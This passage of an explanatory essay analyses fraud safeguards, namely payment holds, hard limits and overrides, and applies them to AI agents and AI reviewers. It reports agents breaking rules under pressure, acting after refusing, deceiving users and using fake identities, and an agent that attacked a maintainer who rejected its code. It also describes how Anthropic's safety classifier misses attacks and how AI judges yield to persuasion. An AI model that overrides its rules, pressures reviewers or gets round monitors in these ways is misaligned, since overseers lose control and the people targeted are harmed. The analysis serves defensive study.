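| Random back-checks with consequences | Strong | Strong |

These ratings are judgements based on the cases above, and no trial has compared the remedies directly. Back-checks rate well in both columns because they test whether an approval was correct, so they can find a wrong one whatever its cause.

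Back-checkers can also be won over. Duflo and colleagues warn that Gujarat's results might fade if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. The trial reduced this risk by using engineering colleges as back-checkers. Their licences covered a different class of plant, so they could never work for the plants they visited.

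## Delays, hard limits and automated reviewers

Random assignment and back-checks make a reviewer harder to win over, but the outcome still depends on a person who may be tired, frightened or deceived. An organisation can reduce that dependence by delaying every request, setting limits that nobody on duty can lift, or having software do the review.

### Waiting periods for payments

A bank that holds large transfers for a day removes the pressure of a fraudster's deadline, as the 24-hour hold did in the example of the fake chief executive. The fraudster then has to keep the victim convinced until the hold ends.

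Since 15 October 2025, seven large banks in Singapore have applied such a hold to accounts of at least S$50,000 (about US$39,000). According to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 Oct 2025*, the hold starts when a transfer would bring total withdrawals in the past 24 hours to more than half of the balance. The bank then delays that transfer and all later ones for 24 hours, or rejects them. A delayed transfer goes through automatically unless the customer cancels it.

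OCBC's *Shared Responsibility Framework* says that customers cannot opt out. They also cannot approve a recipient in advance, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks’ Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025). If either option existed, a fraudster could talk the victim into using it before asking for the money.

How much a day helps depends on how quickly victims come to doubt the story. If a victim has a 3% chance of seeing through it in any given hour, the chance that she still believes it after a day is

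0.97²⁴ ≈ 48%

The hold would then stop about half of these frauds. But a victim who has trusted a fake investment adviser for months may have only a 0.1% chance per hour of realizing the story is false, and 98% of such victims would still believe it a day later. In such cases, Singapore's police can order banks to restrict the victim's own account. They issued 18 of these orders in the year to 30 June 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026).

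Reported scam losses in Singapore fell from S$500.2 million in the first half of 2025 to S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026. Cases with losses of at least S$100,000 fell by 24.5%, compared with 14.4% for all scam cases, as one would expect from a rule that protects large balances. But S$49.4 million of the S$89.6 million fall came from lower losses of cryptocurrency that victims sent from their own crypto accounts or wallets, which the bank hold doesn't cover. The police and other agencies also introduced many other measures in the same period, so the hold's own effect is unknown.

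Fraudsters can also move to payments that the hold doesn't cover. The hold applies only to personal accounts, and losses from business email compromise nearly tripled, to S$57.3 million, though a few large cases could account for much of that. The Singapore Police Force reports that scammers are increasingly asking victims to hand over cash, gold and luxury watches in person.

Delays also burden honest customers. In the *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), the chairman of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank, said that a substantial number of the transfers banks flag turn out to be legitimate. finews.asia's *Singapore Banks Roll Out New Safeguards* gives share purchases as an example of payments that cannot always wait.

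Some customers wanted an exemption for transfers to their own accounts at other banks, and an opposition member of parliament raised the same idea, Fintech News Singapore reported. But the sending bank cannot see who owns an account elsewhere, so it would have to take the customer's word, and scammers already tell victims that they are moving money to a "safety account". The banks do exempt standing orders and payments to recognised billing organisations, which would be much harder for a fraudster to imitate.

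The hold has an exception for urgent transfers, which customers can verify at a branch, at a cash machine or by phone, according to Fintech News Singapore. Checking the customer's identity would achieve little, because victims made the transfers themselves in 80.8% of the scams reported in the first half of 2026. The bank needs to ask what the payment is for, but a victim coached by the scammer may have an answer ready.

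Since 30 October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment by up to 72 hours beyond the normal deadline if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. This inconveniences fewer honest customers than Singapore's automatic trigger, but it only works if a person or system becomes suspicious, which a good deception prevents.

UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported that losses from payments that victims were tricked into making rose by 12% in the first half of 2025, to about £257 million. The rise doesn't show that the holds failed, because losses might have risen more without them, and Britain began requiring banks to reimburse most victims in the same month that the power took effect.

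### Limits that nobody on duty can lift

In the 1870s American banks began fitting time locks to their vaults because robbers were kidnapping cashiers and forcing them to open the door at night. With a time lock, even the correct combination would not work until morning, so threatening the cashier gained the robbers nothing. A broken clock could lock the bank out of its own vault, so makers fitted two or three clocks, any one of which could release the lock.

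A cap on transfers protects a bank customer in a similar way, but only if a fraudster can't persuade her to raise it and then move the money immediately. According to Fintech News Singapore, when a customer of DBS, Singapore's largest bank, raises her limit or adds a new payee, she has to wait for a cooling-off period to end before making transactions under the new settings. Other major banks in Singapore have similar delays for changes to limits and contact details.

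Singapore's banks also let customers lock savings so that nobody can move them through digital banking. By the end of June 2026, about 589,000 customers had locked nearly S$49 billion, or roughly S$83,000 each. A thief who steals a customer's login can't touch this money, though a fraudster who has gained her trust can still persuade her to unlock it. Unlocking takes longer and may require her to see bank staff in person.

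A system that divides control among several keyholders also needs a rule for who can change the system itself. In February 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, although its wallet required several people to sign each transfer. The thieves had tampered with the software that displayed transactions to the signers, who approved what looked like a routine transfer but actually replaced the program that controlled the wallet. After that, the thieves needed no more signatures. A change to the rules should get a stricter check than any payment made under them, because it can authorise all later payments.

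Lost keys create the same problem. Somebody must be able to replace them, and that person can also give a new key to an impostor, as Clorox alleges its help desk did with passwords. A hard limit therefore moves discretion from the person on duty to whoever can change the limit or recover the key. This is still an improvement if that person is harder to reach, has more time and makes such decisions rarely.

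### The cost of having no override

On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525, from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend. The captain knocked, shouted and tried to break the door down. About ten minutes after the descent began, the plane hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

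After the attacks of September 2001, airlines reinforced their cockpit doors so that hijackers could neither force the door nor frighten the crew into opening it. A keypad outside accepted an emergency code in case the pilots were unconscious, but anyone inside could refuse entry and disable the keypad for several minutes. The captain had the authority to enter, knew how to fly the plane and understood the danger, but he still could not get in. The danger was already known, because in 2013 the captain of a Mozambican airliner had locked out his co-pilot and crashed the plane in Namibia, killing 33 people.

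An override that worked from the cabin might have saved the people on both planes, but it would also have given hijackers a reason to threaten flight attendants into using it. Nobody can count the hijackings that the doors have prevented, so it is impossible to know whether they have saved more lives than were lost because of them. After the Germanwings crash, Europe's aviation regulator recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times, which did not weaken the door. The regulator relaxed this advice the following year.

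Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a computer rule that made it almost impossible for doctors to prescribe warfarin, a blood thinner, together with a common antibiotic that can dangerously increase warfarin's effect. They randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to this rule or to normal practice. Clinicians under the rule dropped the order after 57% of alerts, compared with 14% in the other group.

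The rule did very well by that measure, but it also delayed treatment for four patients who needed both drugs. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The researchers ended the trial early because of these delays. Counting only the dangerous orders that the rule stopped would have missed this harm.

A simple calculation shows when an override is worth having. Suppose a bank's 24-hour hold stops 50 frauds a year, worth S$40,000 each, but also delays 200 genuine urgent payments, at an average cost of S$2,000 each. If the bank let staff release urgent payments early, assume they would release all 200 genuine ones, but some of the 50 fraudsters would also persuade them to release theirs.

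| Policy | Harm from delay | Losses from released frauds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override | S$400,000 | S$0 | S$400,000 |
| Override, 10% of frauds released | S$0 | S$200,000 | S$200,000 |
| Override, 20% of frauds released | S$0 | S$400,000 | S$400,000 |
| Override, 60% of frauds released | S$0 | S$1,200,000 | S$1,200,000 |

The override reduces total harm only if staff release fewer than 20% of the frauds. If each delay cost S$20,000 instead, a strict hold would cost S$4 million a year. The override would be better even if every fraud succeeded, because the losses would be S$2 million. A hospital with an unconscious patient resembles this second case, while a company paying a new supplier usually resembles the first.

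The hardest number to find is the share of fraudulent payments that staff would release early. It may be low in the first year and rise once criminals learn what to say. A bank can estimate it by having testers ask for early release, which is safer than waiting to count the losses.

### AI agents that make their own exceptions

Companies increasingly give AI agents a task and rules to follow. The agent is then both requester and reviewer, since it decides whether its own next step complies. Agents don't tire as people do, but several experiments suggest that they can break rules that keep them from reaching their goals.

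In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) gave agents tasks, such as planning trips and using websites, in which the rules conflicted with the goal. One agent had to get a user to Tokyo by nine in the morning without booking a flight. It searched for trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and tried alternatives. It then decided to book a flight "as an exception" because the matter was urgent. When the request contained no urgent language, an agent facing the same dead end told the user that no permitted route existed.

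Across all the tasks, the average share of rules that GPT-4o followed fell from 71% under low pressure to 55% under high pressure. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it fell from 69% to 47%. The share of attempts in which GPT-4o reached its goal rose from 61% to 69%, so breaking rules seems to have helped it succeed.

Asking GPT-4o to criticise its own plan before acting did not help. Its adherence fell by 18 percentage points with this step and by 17 without it. The one-point difference is weak evidence for Jiang and Tang's conclusion that reflection makes the problem worse. Shielding the part of the agent that makes decisions from urgent messages and failed attempts reduced Gemini's drop from 22 points to about 13, but made little difference for GPT-4o.

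Both models are now old, but some newer ones behave similarly. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, on 828 simulated business decisions. The models broke a rule in 8.5% to 40.6% of their actions. All eight refused every time a user openly asked them to exceed a legal limit on investment size, but two exceeded it in more than 90% of cases when they had only a target for returns and nobody suggested breaking the limit.

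Ling and colleagues also ran each agent for 30 rounds and raised its target every ten rounds. In the investment task, all eight models kept to the limit for the first ten rounds. The target then rose beyond what any permitted trade could achieve, and the average violation rate jumped to 87.5%. GPT-5.4 broke the limit every time. When the target stayed constant, no model broke the limit. A company that watched for a gradual rise in violations would have had no warning.

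The result depends on the rule as well as the model. In a task about setting wages, GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash never paid less than the legal minimum, even when meeting their cost target required it. The other five models paid less than the minimum once the target fell below it.

An agent may also refuse a request and then act on it anyway. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that explicitly declined a malicious request but later began inspecting files or making changes, because nothing in the system made the refusal final. A trading system that rejects oversized orders would block them regardless of what the agent had decided or whether it kept to its decision.

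### How Anthropic's classifier decides

No fixed limit can cover everything a coding agent might do, because the same command may be routine in one project and disastrous in another. Anthropic's classifier is meant to judge automatically whether a command is safe in its context. It blocked 89% of the planted commands that human testers mostly approved.

Many actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic explains that Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the user's project without review, partly because programmers can undo such edits. Most other actions, including shell commands and connections to outside services, go to the classifier. Its fast first stage outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, a slower second stage reviews the same information with step-by-step reasoning.

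| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real cases of overreach missed | Simulated data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces the number of mistaken blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 ordinary actions, but it also lets more harmful actions through. Using it may still be safer overall, because users who get a false alarm every few minutes are likely to switch the classifier off. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

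In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up" some work, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination, and organisations can add their own prohibitions. A user who wants one of these actions done must leave the automatic mode or run the command themselves. This again moves discretion to whoever can change the setting. The classifier's standard rules also block changes to the agent's own permissions, to keep the agent from changing the setting itself.

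After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if no user is present. This limit matters because each new attempt gives the agent another chance to get a harmful action through. If each harmful attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass would be 43% after three attempts and 98% after 20. In practice the attempts are not independent, because a second attempt at the same action will often fail for the same reason as the first.

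### What the tests found

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the classifier again with a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic.

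The unseen attacks are the better test, because a developer can fix the examples it has been shown without fixing the underlying weakness. On the unseen attacks, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had originally missed 12% of this set too, it would now miss about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to be real.

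Anthropic also paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to test whether instructions hidden in web pages and other content could make the agent harm its user. None of 720 attempts succeeded with the classifier running. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against the same models without it, so the test is weak evidence of how much the classifier helps. The attempts were also 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, so they were less varied than 720 different attacks.

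Outside researchers have since reported ways of getting past the classifier. Anthropic itself recommends that people still review important changes to live systems.

### Whether AI reviewers yield to rhetoric

Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the classifier's input so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something. The classifier receives only what the user wrote and what the agent is trying to do. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the results of its earlier actions, the classifier performed worse.

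Research on AI judges supports this design. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 AI models whether answers to questions about images were correct. The answers stayed the same, but some came with an explanation.

| What accompanied the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
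| A short justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, including threats and appeals to authority, but were no more effective than an ordinary justification. The judges also accepted more correct answers, so their standard for acceptance had dropped, while their ability to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones had not clearly changed. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so a company that tracked only accuracy would hardly notice that its reviewer's catch rate for wrong answers had dropped from 42% to about 30%.

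Explanations about a different question made the judges more likely to reject an answer, so length or confident wording alone was not enough to persuade them. Two of the newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, but Cai and colleagues found that Luna was also misled on a separate set of questions.

Persuasive wording can raise the scores that older models give, even in mathematics. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, added sentences to wrong solutions, such as a claim that an expert had validated them or that the judge had approved similar work before. These additions raised scores by up to 8%. The starting scores are arguably more worrying, because GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the wrong solutions about four points out of five even without the added sentences.

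A reviewer should consider arguments, but an AI reviewer's decision can also depend on the advocate's skill. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) gave 20 AI judges 15 legal cases on which real appeal judges had disagreed. Other AI models wrote the arguments and were randomly assigned to sides. If the judges had decided purely on the facts and law, an advocate's skill would not have affected the outcome. But the stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge, and sometimes over 90% against the weakest advocate.

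Courts need judges who listen, because a good argument may reveal something the judges had missed. Suttle and Lillis also warn that an AI judge can look independent merely because it cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one. A safeguard against harmful actions benefits less from considering arguments, because an agent with a good reason for an unusual command can explain it to the user, whose permission the classifier does take into account.

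### Many copies of one reviewer

A company with 50 human reviewers has some strict ones and some lenient ones, and a fraudster rarely knows which he will get. If it replaces them with 50 copies of one classifier, a request that fools one copy will probably fool the rest. Asking three copies instead of one adds little because they share the same blind spots, as two human reviewers sometimes do.

Suppose 1,000 companies use the same classifier, which misses 7% of attacks. If its mistakes were random, a given attack would succeed at about 70 companies. If it always misses the same kinds of attack, one of those kinds could succeed at all 1,000. The average miss rate is 7% in both cases, but in the second an attacker can test attacks on their own copy until one works, then use it against every company.

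Copies of an automated reviewer also share improvements. When Anthropic strengthened the classifier after Apollo's tests, it could improve protection for every user at once, whereas retraining thousands of people would take months and work unevenly. Whether a shared reviewer is safer over time depends on whether its developer finds weaknesses faster than attackers do.

Using different models as reviewers should help, because they don't all have the same weaknesses. Cai and colleagues found that the most effective persuasive techniques varied greatly between the judges they tested. But an ordinary explanation lowered the standards of 12 of the 14 judges, so different models can still share a basic weakness. Fixed rules in ordinary software, such as a transfer cap, fail in different ways from an AI reviewer, so adding them is more useful than adding another copy of the same reviewer.

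The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, notes that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and warns that people may struggle to verify that oversight. If one model does the work, reviews it and then audits the reviews, the company may have three approvals that all fail on the same request.

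## Would a capable AI persuader attack the procedure or the decision?

An AI persuader is an AI system that tries to change what people believe or do, for a human operator or for its own ends. Suppose one wants the $2 million payment from the first example. It could convince the real chief executive that the acquisition is a good idea, and she would confirm the payment when the clerk called her back. Or it could try to persuade the people who run the safeguards instead. Counting the chief executive, it has four possible targets.

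| Target | What this person has to believe | Result in the imagined company |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | The action is a good idea | The chief executive orders the payment herself |
| Person who grants exceptions | The case is urgent and probably genuine | An accounts manager lets the clerk skip the call-back tonight |
| Reviewer | The request meets the requirements, or refusing it will cause trouble | The finance director signs |
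| Whoever writes the rules | The step isn't worth the delay | The board exempts acquisitions from the 24-hour hold |

Persuading the decision-maker leaves the procedure intact, but an exception or a rule change removes part of it. Approaching a reviewer, such as the finance director, also leaves the procedure intact if the persuader gives her good arguments for the acquisition, but it is an attack on the procedure if the persuader threatens her job.

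### The case for attacking the procedure

The argument that a capable persuader would attack the procedure has four premises:

1. An adversary takes the route with the best chance of success, after allowing for cost.
2. An exception needs only a belief that the case is urgent and probably genuine, which is easier to create than a belief that the action is right.
3. An adversary can reuse a success, because a story that worked on one clerk will often work on another.
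4. An AI can approach many employees, patiently and cheaply.

An adversary who can choose his route gets the better of the two chances in the earlier formula, *a* through the exception and 1 − *d* through review:

max(*a*, 1 − *d*)

With the earlier figures, he succeeds 90% of the time through the exception and 5% of the time through review. If the prize is $2 million, the exception is worth $1.8 million to him on average and review is worth $100,000. He would choose review only if the exception cost him at least $1.7 million more than review.

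Greater persuasive skill wouldn't necessarily change the choice to attack the procedure. If an AI argued so well that the reviewer missed three times as many harmful requests, 15% would get through review, still far below the 90% it could get through by attacking the procedure. On these numbers, the AI would have no reason to attack the decision unless it could persuade the reviewer to approve nine out of ten harmful requests.

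But to choose the best route, a persuader has to know how likely each one is to work. An outsider may not know that an exception exists, let alone how often staff grant it. An AI assistant that reads the company's email could find out both. The argument therefore applies better to an insider, or to an outsider who has already tested the company, than to an outsider making a first call.

### How much belief an exception needs

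By the earlier threshold, *H* / (*H* + *L*), a reviewer could be right to grant a police emergency request that is only a little over 2% likely to be genuine, because someone may die if it is refused. The threshold is usually much higher for company payments. If a false payment costs $2 million and delaying a real one by a day costs $20,000, the threshold is 2,000,000 / 2,020,000, or about 99%, so a manager would need to be almost certain the request was genuine before letting anyone skip the call-back. The premise that exceptions need less belief therefore holds for medical and police emergencies but not for most payments, if the person granting the exception weighs the harms correctly.

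A persuader can change this calculation by lying about the cost of delay. If it convinces the manager that the company will lose $50 million unless the money arrives tonight, the threshold drops to about 4%. The manager then needs evidence of that cost as much as evidence of the caller's identity, but she is much less likely to ask for evidence of the cost.

Many staff approve requests without weighing them. Clorox alleges that its help desk reset passwords for a caller who gave no proof of identity and claimed no emergency. When staff have already stopped doing a check, an adversary needs hardly any persuasive skill, so a highly capable AI has little advantage over an ordinary thief.

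### Cheap repetition helps on both routes

An AI that is patient and can make repeated attempts with little effort can more easily attack the decision as well as the procedure. If review stops 95% of harmful requests and attempts are independent, 45 attempts give a 90% chance that at least one succeeds, the same chance as a single attempt through the exception. An AI that can rewrite its proposal that many times may therefore not need the exception.

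What prevents this is somebody noticing the failures. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *w* the chance that a failed attempt raises an alarm that ends the campaign. An adversary who keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability

*s* / (1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *w*))

| Route | One attempt | Unlimited attempts, *w* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal review | 5% | 21% |
| Exception path | 90% | 98% |
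| Stricter exception path | 30% | 68% |

With no alarms, every figure in the last column would be 100%. Reporting failed attempts protects normal review well because an adversary needs many tries to get through it. It protects a loose exception path much less, because most adversaries succeed there before anyone has a failure to report. A company that adds alarms without tightening its exceptions therefore gives the persuader a stronger reason to attack the procedure.

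AI makes attempts at persuasion cheap. In one of the experiments below, professional canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23. Generating the AI's side of a similar conversation costs well under £1.

Attacks on the procedure and attacks on the decision can both be reused, so reusability doesn't clearly favour either. A false emergency can work on one company after another, and so can an argument that fools a widely used AI reviewer.

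### How well AI changes opinions

In 2025, the evidence that AI persuades better than people was still mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier studies and found no significant difference overall. The standardised difference was 0.02, and researchers usually call even 0.2 small. But the analysis covered only a few studies, and the model, the subject and the design of the conversation together explained about 82% of the variation between them. AI could therefore have done much better or much worse than people in some settings, even though the average difference was near zero.

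*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz with money at stake. The first version of the study, led by team member Philipp Schoenegger, had 1,242 participants, and persuaders tried to steer quiz takers towards right or wrong answers. People followed wrong advice about 46% of the time when it came from the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 35% of the time when it came from a person paid to persuade them. The quiz is closer to fraud than a political discussion is, because people can lose money by believing a lie, but quiz takers have no procedure to follow.

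The most demanding comparison of AI and human persuaders so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The table shows how much their ratings changed relative to those of people who had chatted about something neutral.

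| Human persuaders | Number | Points of opinion change | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, no individual persuader in the first two experiments beat the AI's average.

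The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to replies of similar length and delay. Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Under the limits, the AI also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims predicted how persuasive each group of persuaders was. Accurate and inaccurate claims worked about equally well, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

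A company can defend against this at little expense by requiring exception requests on a short form with fixed fields, such as the supplier's registration number and the name of someone to call. The AI would lose much of its advantage because it couldn't give the manager 37 claims that she has no time to check. False claims would also be easier to find.

The AI's advantage may not carry over to the telephone either. An AI with a synthetic voice, like a person, has to speak slowly enough for the listener to follow, so it can't deliver five times as much information in the same call. It could still make thousands of calls at once.

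Tailoring a message to its target helps less than one might expect, or at least less consistently. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an experiment with about 77,000 British participants, found that factual detail mattered more than personalisation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting results on this point and notes that most experiments concern public policy and Western participants. If tailoring adds little, a persuader may gain more from finding an employee who already skips the check than from learning what would persuade a careful one.

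The effects of persuasion also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This wouldn't trouble a fraudster, because a payment takes only minutes to approve. But a persuader who wants a lasting effect may do better to target a rule than a single decision. A chief executive who is persuaded may change her mind back within months, whereas a rule that the board relaxes usually stays relaxed until someone proposes restoring it. That makes the people who write the rules valuable targets, although changing a rule often takes several people and several meetings, which gives them time to raise doubts.

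### From opinions to actions

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both whether people agreed with a proposal and whether they did what they were asked, in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. After a conversation of about seven minutes, people in the first experiment were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition than people who had discussed something neutral. In the second, the difference was 19.7 points. Signing took slightly more effort than ticking a box, because participants had to enter a name and email address on a separate website.

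The AI's effect on opinions was almost unrelated to its effect on signatures, with a correlation of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. Packing the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for obtaining signatures, at 16.2 points. The best strategy for signatures, at 23.7 points, let the AI combine techniques such as making a concrete plan to act and asking for small commitments first.

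Conversation increased signatures mostly among people who already supported the cause, but changed opinions mostly among those who didn't. This gives some support to the argument that a persuader would attack the procedure. A help-desk agent already wants to help the caller, and a clerk already wants to please the chief executive. The persuader only has to get them to act on those wishes, without changing their minds about anything important.

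But signing a petition breaks no rule and takes little effort. Donating in the fourth experiment on expert persuaders also broke no rule, and it cost participants at most £1, since they were choosing how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus, compared with 6.6% for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. It is unknown whether the AI would keep this advantage when persuading a clerk to skip a call-back, which would put her job at risk.

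Phishing experiments at least involve deception. In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues sent emails to 101 volunteers and recorded who clicked the link. About 54% clicked when AI tools researched the person and wrote the email without human help, the same share as when human experts wrote it. Only 12% clicked in a generic email. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real 20-point gap between the AI and the experts. AI that only matches experts is still a serious problem, because it can write individual emails to far more people than they can.

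In another 2024 experiment, João Figueiredo and colleagues had an AI voice system telephone 240 volunteers playing employees. About half gave away information they were supposed to protect, including a third of those who had received the clearest warnings about such calls. The information was fictional and there were no human callers for comparison, so the experiment shows that AI can do this, but not that it does it better than a person.

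Studies of whether people recognise synthetic voices don't measure whether a caller can persuade someone to skip a safeguard. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), participants heard the opening of scam calls in human and AI voices, but the clips contained no requests for information or action. A clerk may obey the caller or make the call-back, whether or not they believe the voice is real.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

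All of these experiments assigned the persuader a target, so evidence on whom an AI approaches when it can choose has to come from incidents outside experiments. In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a free charting tool that programmers download about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The project requires every new contribution to involve a human who understands the code, and it had set this task aside for beginners.

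The agent then published an article about Shambaugh. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of his first post, the agent searched the internet for his personal information, accused him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition, and presented invented details as fact. Willison records that it posted a link to the article in the discussion of the rejected code and told Shambaugh to "Judge the code, not the coder". Shambaugh called this an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper", meaning someone who decides what enters software that many others depend on.

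The agent first tried to win the decision by submitting code for review in the normal way. When a rule blocked it, the agent called the rule discriminatory and pressured the reviewer. "Judge the code" is an argument for dropping the procedure and considering only the merits. It may persuade many readers because it sounds fair, even though the rule existed partly to spare volunteers from judging large amounts of machine-written code.

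Neither approach worked. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the maintainers later found the improvement too fragile to be worth including anyway. But about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent. Most of these came from people who had read its article rather than his account or the full discussion. A maintainer who expects an attack like this may approve the next request to avoid trouble, even if the change isn't good enough to include.

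It is uncertain how far the agent acted on its own. An anonymous person came forward as its operator and said they hadn't ordered, written or read the article before it appeared. The operator had told the agent to answer comments itself, and its personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote the article. These remain one well-informed victim's estimates because no complete record of the agent's activity is public.

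### Agents that deceive, and agents that just act

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, accidentally caused a more serious incident between 25 and 28 July 2026, when agents in its cybersecurity tests acted against real people and organisations. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports 19 cases in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

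In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It used fake online identities to try to persuade a human maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer rejected it in ordinary review. The accounts that pressed for Jia Tan's promotion in the xz attack may have been fake identities used in a similar way.

The UK AI Security Institute had switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters and given the agents internet access, and some of its prompts contained mistakes, Scientific American reports. In some runs, though, agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended. Cyber Daily reports that the testers hadn't thought they needed to tell the models to avoid social engineering. The institute says that these versions of the models are not on sale and that it has no clear sign of similar activity outside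 testing. The incident shows that capable agents will sometimes deceive a reviewer without being told to, but a rate from two hacking challenges can't be applied to a finance department.

Many agents act without trying to persuade anybody. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, scores each case on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task (overreach) and on what it did to hide this (deception). Deception in this sense mostly happens after the act, whereas an agent would use persuasion beforehand to get permission.

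In 25 of the 44 cases, agents both overreached and deceived. In five, they took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. METR doesn't count attempts to persuade, so the catalogue can't show how often agents seek an exception compared with acting without one, but it does document dozens of cases in which an agent went ahead without one. An agent with the technical ability to make a payment may never ask the clerk to waive the call-back.

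None of the 44 agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs. Even with a random sample of this size, the true share could be as high as about 7%, and these cases are far from random. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents, mostly published by Anthropic, and two from companies that asked not to be named. The catalogue also leaves out anything companies didn't notice or chose not to report.

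A rule written in a manual constrains an AI that can act directly much less than a rule enforced by software. If the bank's system refuses any payment without a recorded call-back, the AI has to persuade someone, forge the record or break into the system. The argument about four human targets therefore applies mainly where the organisation has prevented the AI from acting directly.

### Why a persuader might prefer the decision

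The argument for attacking the procedure applies best when the persuader is a stranger. Many people already ask AI systems for advice, and a trusted adviser can argue for the decision much more effectively. If a chief executive asks her AI assistant which competitor to buy, and it recommends a company that the assistant's operator secretly controls, she will order the payment herself. The call-back will succeed, and waiting 24 hours will change nothing unless somebody uses the time to examine the deal. If the finance director consults the same assistant about the contract, both executives may sign on the advice of a single source.

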